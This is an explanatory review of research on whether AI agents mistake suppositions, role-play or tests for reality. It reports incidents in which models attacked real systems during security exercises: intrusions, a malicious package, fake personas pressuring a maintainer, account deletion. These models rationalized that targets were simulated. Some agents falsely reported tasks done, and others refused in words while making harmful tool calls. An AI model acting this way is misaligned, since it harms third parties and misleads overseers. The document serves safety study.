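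The experiment suggests that unlabelled fiction can disturb a model's judgement of real facts, and that made-up names are riskier than famous ones. This matters for agents because test environments are full of made-up companies and servers. The prompt didn't label any of these sentences as fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how well models handle labelled fiction.

Dies and colleagues also retrained a truth probe with the fictional or invented sentences labelled as true. In every subject, this changed the probe's classification of fewer than 8% of true statements. This test changed only the probe's labels, whereas the prompting test gave the models the invented sentences and the true statement together. The result therefore does not show that the models' representations stayed stable while their answers changed.

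Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did measure what happens to activations when a model reads a statement in context. They recorded the activations just before the model gave a true answer and just before it gave a false one. The difference between the two is a truth vector, v. They compared the vector with context (v_c) and without it (v_n) by the angle between them:

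θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) )

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and moved closer together in the middle ones, but never became identical. In the later layers, the angle between them usually stayed about the same, but in three of the models it grew again when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Llama's final layer, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Context also tended to make the vector longer, most consistently in Llama.

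After a model has read a page of context, the direction that a probe learned from bare statements may therefore be out of date. If the vector has turned by 60 degrees, the probe measures only half of the vector's length, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. False suppositions are likely to cause this problem, since they too contradict what the model has learned. But Adarsh and colleagues presented their passages as information, and a model might process the same passage differently after the word "suppose".

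### From a reading to an action

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared what models said with what they did, without using probes. For example, they checked whether a model supported veganism and whether it then chose a vegan restaurant. They measured both before and after the model had debated another model, faced ten rounds of persuasion or read long political texts. The table shows the share of cases in which the answer or the action changed.

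| Model and activity | Stated view changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5's stated views changed more than its actions, while Claude's actions changed more than its stated views. In the persuasion experiments, stated views changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who asked an agent about its views early in a session could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour. Specific facts in the texts seemed to matter little. Grok 4 still changed its stated view in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out.

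Recognizing a frame may not help a model act accordingly either. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Models with reasoning switched on accepted them 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet than when she was asserting it. These models clearly took account of whether she meant the words, but they often recalled the paradox by name in their reasoning, and their judgements as listeners didn't match what they would say as speakers. An agent could likewise know that suppositions aren't assertions and still mishandle its own suppositions.

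A probe can predict behaviour without detecting its cause. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent would ask a question or act, and its predictions were almost perfect when it was read just before the choice. But for the Qwen models, a classifier given only the content of the request did nearly as well, so the probe may simply have picked up features of the request. Testing for a cause requires changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too. One such test isn't always enough, because the effect can depend on the preceding conversation. In Gemma, pushing the activations in a direction that normally produced more "yes" answers produced fewer after the chakras conversation.

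It is also hard to interpret a finding that changing the activations along a probe's direction has little effect. The model may not be using what it represents, or the probe may have found only part of what guides the model's actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model's winnings in a game with what it would have won by acting on the belief the probe found. The shortfall shows that the model failed to use accurate information, whether or not the probe found everything that guides its actions.

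A low probe score for "the check has passed" during the supposition would be some evidence that the administrator's agent hasn't taken it for a fact, but it wouldn't rule out a deletion. The fine-tuned role-play models still defended claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for claims one standard deviation above. An agent could also issue the deletion command because it is acting out a role.

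A more useful experiment would score the sentence during the supposition, after it ends, and after the agent has read a real "pass" in the log. If the first and third scores were the same, the probe would not distinguish supposing from believing. If they differed, researchers could run the agent on a test server, remove that difference from its activations, and see whether it then deletes the original.

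## Role-play, hypothetical questions and real tool calls

Before the backup check runs, the administrator's agent could treat the idea of deleting the original in three different ways.

- It could describe the act, by writing "I would delete the original" or, in a role-play, "I'm deleting everything!" Neither line contains a command, so the harness does nothing.
- It could perform the act in character. Someone has asked it to play a panicking administrator, and it issues a deletion command because the character would.
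- It could perform the act outright. Someone has asked what it would do if the check had passed, and it issues the command as the next step of the job.

Reminding an agent of the word "suppose" should help if it deletes the original outright. But an agent that deletes it while playing a character may already know that it is role-playing and have overlooked only that the command will reach a real server, so telling it "remember, this is a game" could make things worse.

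### Describing an act and issuing it

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, compared a model's stated choice of action with the tool call it issues. They used conflicts in which the model can keep its goal only by doing some harm. In one, the model will go offline for ten minutes unless it sends a company's secret model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside panel. They wrote 94 such conflicts as short scenarios and gave them to one fairly old model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

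The model had to choose its next step by picking one of two lettered options, describing the step in a sentence, or calling one of five tools. The tool calls were not executed. For the lettered options, Jaipersaud and Creager used the probability the model gave each letter. For the other two formats, they collected ten responses per conflict, and a second model judged whether each response chose the harm, refused it and accepted the loss of the goal, or did neither, for instance by escalating the decision.

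| Form of answer | Harm | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered option | 37.5% | 62.5% | not available |
| Sentence | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

This model issued harmful tool calls far more often than its answers about what it would do suggested.

Some of the rise probably comes from how the prompts presented refusal. The request for a sentence included the option to "explicitly refuse or escalate". The request for a tool call didn't mention refusing and allowed no prose, so the model could refuse only by calling the finish_task tool with the status "declined", one of four possible statuses. The prompt also contained a note about how attempts at the "target harm" would count, which no real agent would see.

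With the five tools, the model could also escalate or use a tool for the harmless alternative that each scenario offered. But these responses rose by only about 5 percentage points, while refusals fell by 31 and harmful choices rose by 26.

Two other results from the same paper suggest that the refusal option mattered a good deal. In a simpler test, the model answered a two-option question with one letter and then chose between two tools, one for the harm and one for declining, which the prompt described in the same format. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each letter in turn as the model's answer. The model issued the harmful call in 71 of 2,520 responses after the refusing letter and in 2,483 of 2,520 after the harmful letter. So having to issue a call did little to make the model choose harm when declining was just as easy, although it may have chosen the matching tool because the letter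 was already in the transcript.

The other result comes from a simulated mailbox, where the prompt explained when to use the status "declined". When the relevant messages were open and the harmful action was named, 45.3% of runs ended with the harm, close to the 47.8% for sentences. The mailbox differed from the scenarios in several other ways, so this could be a coincidence. A direct test would add a plainly named "refuse" tool to the 94 scenarios and measure how much of the 26-point rise remained. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that what a model describes doing can differ from the calls it makes, but weak evidence that issuing a call itself makes a model more harmful.

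### What the fictional detail did

The scenarios had already changed the model's choices before any tools came in. Jaipersaud and Creager also put the same conflicts to the model in a few bare lines, with the same two lettered options. For each version, they computed a margin d, the model's score for the harmful letter minus its score for the refusing one. The probability of the harmful letter is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The line that best fits the 94 conflicts is

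d(scenario) = −7.53 + 1.10 × d(bare).

If the model was evenly split on a conflict in the bare version, d = 0. On this line, the margin for that conflict falls to −7.53 in the scenario version, a probability of about 0.05%. The added context moved the model strongly towards refusal but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most risky.

The "fictional context" in this experiment is extra detail, such as names, deadlines and an accreditation panel, and the prompt in the published example contains no statement that the scenario is made up. The experiment therefore does not show that models are more careful inside a fiction.

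The result also applies only to lettered options, which describe the harm bluntly. In the conflict about the model weights, the harmful option had a probability of 84% in the bare version and less than 0.1% in the scenario. Yet when the model had to describe its next step in the same scenario, it chose the harm in all ten responses, as it did in all ten tool calls. The lettered option described the act as transferring proprietary weights to "an unauthorized outside party", whereas the model wrote that it would send the checkpoint bundle to the panel's evidence mailbox. A model can apparently propose an act that it refuses when the act is described more bluntly.

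The mailbox prompts truthfully told the model that all the people, records and consequences were synthetic, so it is hard to call a harmful tool call there a leak. The rate of harm fell from 45.3% to 25.4% when the model had to work out the harmful action itself, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. The 2.8% figure is weak evidence of restraint, because 84% of those runs ended with neither harm nor refusal. In one of them, the model listed the inbox, read one message unrelated to the conflict and closed the task.

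### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five more models, all open-weight. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, they gave each model matched versions of harmful requests, some in plain chat and some with tools available, including tools for changing a student's grade and wiring money. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat. Command R 7B made an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version for 10% of the requests it had refused in chat, the lowest rate of the five, and Qwen3-14B did so for 52%, the highest. Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions reduced the rate in every model. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

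These calls were also only text that no software executed. The versions differed in their prompts as well as their tools, since the tool prompts named particular tools and the chat prompts didn't mention any.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a refusal direction in each model's activations, using the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower when tools were available, and in all five, lower activation predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model stopped calling tools, and at least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether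 a model acts much more than which action it chooses.

A model's text can contradict its tool calls even within a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models with mock tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same sequence in open-weight models. An administrator who read only the final message would think the model had not made the call.

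None of these requests was a supposition. But the results count against the natural precaution of asking an agent what it would do and then giving it the tools if the answer is good. If the agent says it would wait for the backup check, that is some evidence that it will, but not enough to justify risking customer records.

### Who is playing the role

A person who is pretending still has beliefs that are not part of the game. The student who acted out a call to the police didn't press the buttons, because she knew the telephone worked. It is less clear what could similarly keep a language model from taking real actions when it plays a role.

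Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that there is no true voice with beliefs of its own behind the characters a chatbot plays, and that "it is role-play all the way down". A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers give it an opening passage that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. It doesn't settle on a definite character in advance. It keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, so a user can change the role without meaning to. Similarly, if someone plays twenty questions with the model and has it generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, and each will fit everything it said earlier, because it never picked an object.

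Building on this idea, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something roughly like a character in a story. This would explain some odd behaviour, such as when a Claude model running vending machines promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also gives the assistant a privileged place among the characters a model can play, and suggests that many of the others have no stable profile.

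### When the role has tools

Shanahan and colleagues write that once an agent can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and really being one "starts to look a little moot". Someone tricked into sending real money has still lost it, even if the agent was only playing the role of a fraudster.

On this account, an agent playing a panicking administrator can be expected to delete the database if the story would naturally continue that way. Any restraint has to come from the role itself or from the software around the model. So it should be safer to write the truth about the tools into the role ("you are performing this part for a user, on a machine where commands are real") than to write only "you are a panicking administrator". This is an inference from the account and needs testing. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base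 models, and they thought it unclear how well the account fits models with further training, which today's agents all have.

The persona selection model suggests a more hopeful prediction. When a user asks the agent to play a panicking administrator, the language model may still be playing the Assistant, who in turn plays the administrator. If so, the Assistant's knowledge and caution should remain, and the agent should write the administrator's panic without running the command.

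The evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, a text in the user's voice proposed a coin flip and broke off just before the result. Heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant one that it strongly disprefers. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the underlying base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Some of the Assistant's preferences evidently persist when the model writes someone else's lines. The case of the model that withdrew Darwin's claims about the aether while still speaking as Darwin is consistent with this.

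However, Marks and colleagues also cite a study which found that some conversations, including emotional ones, moved a model's activations away from the Assistant and made the model behave less like an assistant. Playing a panicking administrator could have the same effect, because the part is emotional. They also leave open whether a model sometimes replaces the Assistant with another character, in which case the Assistant would not be there to hold back the command.

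Researchers could test this with a version of Van Leeuwen's muddy field, in which an agent plays the panicking administrator on a practice server. They would then interrupt with what looks like a genuine problem, as Chris did when his boot was stuck. If the Assistant is playing the part, it should drop the role before issuing another command. If the administrator has replaced the Assistant, the agent may treat the interruption as part of the scene.

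The story around a task can also affect an agent's actions, even if the role stays the same. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. The games had the same kinds of action and the same stages. They ran three models through the games with ten different personalities, for 1,890 sessions in all. The models talked to people most in the medical story, read documents most in the computer story and ran tests most in the detective story. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the personality did. In two of the three stories, the favoured action was associated with a lower chance of success in most of the models.

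Personalities stayed most consistent from one story to another when their descriptions pointed to a concrete action, such as "prefers learning through conversation". When Wang and colleagues removed such words from one description, that personality's consistency across stories fell by 95%. The study used old models and harmless games, but an administrator who wants to keep a role within limits should probably name the forbidden commands rather than rely on describing the character as careful.

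### Pretexts in live use

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, observed agents in more realistic conditions. For two weeks in February 2026, the agents had email accounts, a chat server and a command line on their own virtual machines, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Files describing each agent's personality and instructions entered its context at every turn, and the agents could rewrite these files.

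A researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash let slip that there was a secret, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the password was gone.

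A fiction led to a real act here, but this wasn't a leak, because nobody had told Ash that the password was made up. The fiction also doesn't explain much, since the reset would have been just as excessive if the password had been real, and Natalie would still not have been Ash's owner. In several other cases, Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

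In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Unlike role-play, this pretext doesn't depend on anything being unreal, because legitimate testers also attack real systems, with the owner's permission. An agent can therefore understand exactly what its commands will do and still run them because it was misled about who authorized them.

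If a user asks an agent only to write a plan and the agent carries it out, that would be a purer case of assumed content turning into action. Good evidence of this is scarce. The complaints about Cursor's plan mode come from real use, but forum posts can't show how often this happens. Lim and Neo counted unrequested edits, but in sessions with a simulated user. Companies that run coding agents could get a better figure by counting how many plan-only sessions in their logs contain a command that changed something.

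## Real systems treated as a simulation in 2026

The opposite error is much better documented. In 2026 two organizations discovered that agents had attacked real people and companies during security tests. Both searched their logs for further cases, then reran the agents from the middle of the recorded sessions to find out why they had attacked.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. In these security tests, the solver must retrieve a planted secret from a target system. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

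- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command didn't work, though the model tried to give up seven more times. It broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In the worst, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.
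- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target on the internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

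The first search of the logs covered about 141,000 runs and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places them in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project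 and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection to let the agents download tools, so Mythos 5 can't have been misled by a false statement that there was no internet. But the exercise mixed a simulated network with the real internet, and the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to think, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs, so the misconfiguration doesn't explain everything.

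Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He said the incidents were alike in that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that there was no internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. On this account, they were in the same position as the administrator's agent when someone wrongly tells it that both servers are practice copies.

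In September Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

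Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, but it now thinks the false statement about the internet explains less than it did before. The statement explains why a model would start by assuming that everything was simulated, but a model that runs for ten hours or more has many chances to find out otherwise.

### Three readings

The agents may have treated real servers as simulated because they mistakenly believed they were. They may instead have rationalized, talking themselves into that belief so that they could continue, or they may have been indifferent to whether the servers were real.

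These readings predict different results when researchers change the evidence and rerun the model. If the model is honestly mistaken, better evidence should change both its statements and its actions. If it is rationalizing, it should explain the better evidence away, and its errors should favour whatever lets it continue. If it is indifferent, it may state that the target is real and attack it anyway. Different readings can also be true at different times, since a model might start with an honest assumption and later keep it because it is convenient.

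The word "belief" works well as shorthand when a model's answers, actions and activations agree, but in these incidents they often didn't. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### How the models read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the model's incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The instances classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

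This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the original model was working on a task and could skip answering. Those instances also hadn't read that there was no internet access. A model that has read this has good reason to doubt that a realistic-looking target is real, because designers of such exercises often include realistic details.

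But enough evidence should overcome that doubt. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that the network is simulated, and each sign of realism is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After three independent signs, the probability that the network is real is about 56%. The signs wouldn't be fully independent, because a good replica would produce many of them together, but Mythos 5 saw far more than three.

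The model noted that the package registry "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It believed this partly because it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for its secure connections, which were genuine, and partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign of staging. When security scanners later installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

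Mythos 5 treated "this is simulated" as a supposition, which holds regardless of later evidence. It took convincing details only as signs of how elaborate the simulation was. That would have been fine in a thought experiment, but the model was acting on the claim as if it were a belief.

The internal research model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed. For instance, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a separate instance shown the same pieces one at a time judged that 66% did. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the original model was considering the question. When Anthropic reran the investigation, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of cases that it was in a simulation.

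The model always conceded some bias when asked. That is weak evidence, because the question had already described how the model explained away signs that the systems were real, and models often agree with what a pointed question suggests.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. If only its instructions had misled it, the model should have been most confident at the beginning that the systems were simulated, before it had seen much of the internet. Instead, it became more confident as evidence to the contrary accumulated, which favours the explanation that it was rationalizing.

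The model may instead have come to treat its own repetition as evidence, because each time it wrote that something was simulated, the sentence became part of its context. This could gradually make a model falsely certain even if it had no stake in the conclusion. The answers also changed abruptly when the harness replaced the context with a summary, falling to nearly zero after the first summary and jumping to about 40% after the second. A summary adds no new evidence about the internet, so the wording of the context must have influenced the answers.

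Examining a model's arguments helps to determine whether the task itself was biasing it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined AISI's most serious case. They asked several models whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. One common argument was that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. Models reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable and every other route looked blocked, so its designers must have intended the maintainer as a target.

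All the invalid arguments were for the maintainer being simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the maintainer was real, and one would expect worse arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one, whatever the motive. Two other points are more persuasive evidence of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The circular arguments also start by assuming that the task must have a solution, as one would expect if the wish to finish it were shaping the conclusion.

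### Whether the truth would have stopped them

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, to see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the tool outputs to make the internet look more obviously real. In 88% of runs, the model then said the target might be real, compared with about 11% before. It still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant for the exercise, in about 45% of runs. In one run it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

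Saying that a target *might* be real is a weak admission, so the model may have been less indifferent than this suggests. At the end of the resampled runs, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Only 17% of answers acknowledged this with the added signs of realism, compared with 10% without them, and the difference was within the margin of error. These figures combine action 67 with the earlier action 58. The edits may therefore have changed the model's passing remarks much more than its conclusion.

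Anthropic next added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it. An agent that didn't care whether its target was real would have had no reason to look. The model apparently needed to be able to call the target simulated, but it accepted weak grounds for doing so.

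The model's answers under questioning fit this. When it conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took this back and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate from 5% to 1 or 2%. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases.

AISI's results are harder to explain by a mistaken belief that better information would correct. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary the harness had written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it about the situation instead.

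With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model stopped in most runs but continued in 3 of 25.

It is unclear why one sentence worked for Anthropic when 16 clarifications failed for AISI. Placement may be one reason, since Anthropic put its sentence in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. Run length may be another, since AISI let its runs continue for longer, and Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

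The evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real person and carried on, because one continuation of the summary answered the question and another carried out the attack. The attacking continuation may never have considered the question, just as a model in a tool-use test can act differently from how it says it would. Across the models AISI tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when their answers acknowledged harm to real people, but only three showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

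The attacking runs with no reasoning about harm suggest careless indifference, since the model could have worked out that it might hurt someone and didn't try. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test. Mythos 5's stated reasons for failing to complete an attack were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's were mainly that attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

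### When the stated conclusion controls the act

The internal research model's behavior depended heavily on whether it thought the situation was real. In the incident, it stopped after recognizing the name of a real company, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But when Anthropic resampled the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic then inserted statements at the start of the model's reasoning.

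| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral statement in the reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the situation is simulated | 0% |
| Statement that the situation is real | 100% |

This is strong evidence against indifference in this model, at least at this point in the run. The model always backed off once its reasoning contained a flat statement that the situation was real. On its own, it seldom reached that conclusion, even when it could see the company's name. But the experiment doesn't show that the model's own conclusions are honest, because a rationalized conclusion in its reasoning might control its behaviour equally well.

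A 5.5% rate could still be enough to stop a long attack eventually. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500, since 1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43 and 1 − 0.945⁵⁰ ≈ 0.94. The chances would be lower if a model that has decided to continue tends to keep doing so. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

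The pressure to finish the task seems to have mattered here too. When Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In another experiment, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model left the real systems alone in every run, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated, and an agent that keeps looking will eventually find one that seems to be.

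Anthropic asked the model whether it would proceed if the target were certainly real. In 225 of 300 responses, it answered that it would not attack real targets. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the actual target was simulated or after narrowing what it planned to do. Its answer to the hypothetical was correct, but restrained it only if it also accepted that the target was real.

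### A real target that seemed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning described the site as a real website with real users, and when asked, it identified the company as real 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it claimed to have permission to attack. It usually justified this by saying that the company had an arrangement with the organizers, since the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name.

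An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise can normally assume that its targets aren't real and that it is allowed to attack them. Opus 4.7 stopped assuming the targets weren't real but still assumed it was allowed to attack them. So although it never took the company for a simulation, it treated a real system as part of the exercise.

Anthropic added different kinds of information to the transcript to test what would stop the model from engaging with the company's site. The table shows how often the model engaged with the site after each addition.

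| Added information | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record of an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, but the registration record made little, which is unsurprising because the model had already identified the company as real. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to prevent such an attack by making real systems look more real.

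The best reading of this incident is that Opus 4.7 acted on a mistaken belief, though negligently. It questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover one. Asked to divide its confidence among three explanations of the site, it gave an average probability of 25% that it was attacking a real company unrelated to the exercise.

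The early version of Opus 4.6 resembles it. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but it described the targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in about 1%. Anthropic has not run resampling experiments on that incident, so this comparison rests mainly on what the model wrote and on its answers to follow-up questions.

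### Signs in the activations

A model's activations might show whether it internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. Anthropic tried to check this with two methods, the T-lens and a natural language autoencoder. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words.

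The T-lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in similar control sentences. The sentences themselves contained no hedging. The model may therefore have been less certain than it sounded, but the difference is small. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the method gives the same result when a model correctly says it is in a simulation.

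Anthropic also looked for descriptions of the model rationalizing. These appeared consistently in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They also appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the internal model disavowed attacking real targets and then continued. Anthropic found no reliable signal of rationalizing in answers where the internal model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped.

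That contrast is suggestive but has an innocent explanation. A model writing an argument for continuing will produce activations that the autoencoder can accurately describe as "building a justification for continuing", even if the model has nothing to hide. The method can also invent details. Anthropic considers these findings inconclusive on their own, and they don't come close to showing that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth. Anthropic found no sign of deliberately hidden doubt in the internal model's reasoning.

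### Replications and their confound

A few incidents can't show how common the behaviour is, so both organizations built simulated versions. In Anthropic's version, an automated auditor gave models a broken capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. AISI generated 100 simulated scenarios, each built around a cybersecurity challenge, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows the four models that both organizations tested.

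| Model | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic's test) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of the four in each test, but results for the others differed widely between tests. This is partly because Anthropic counted more acts as severe, including faking an identity. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Most of its AISI runs also ended early because it had filled its context window. Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so its percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

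In Anthropic's test, models did severe harm only when their reasoning expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors.

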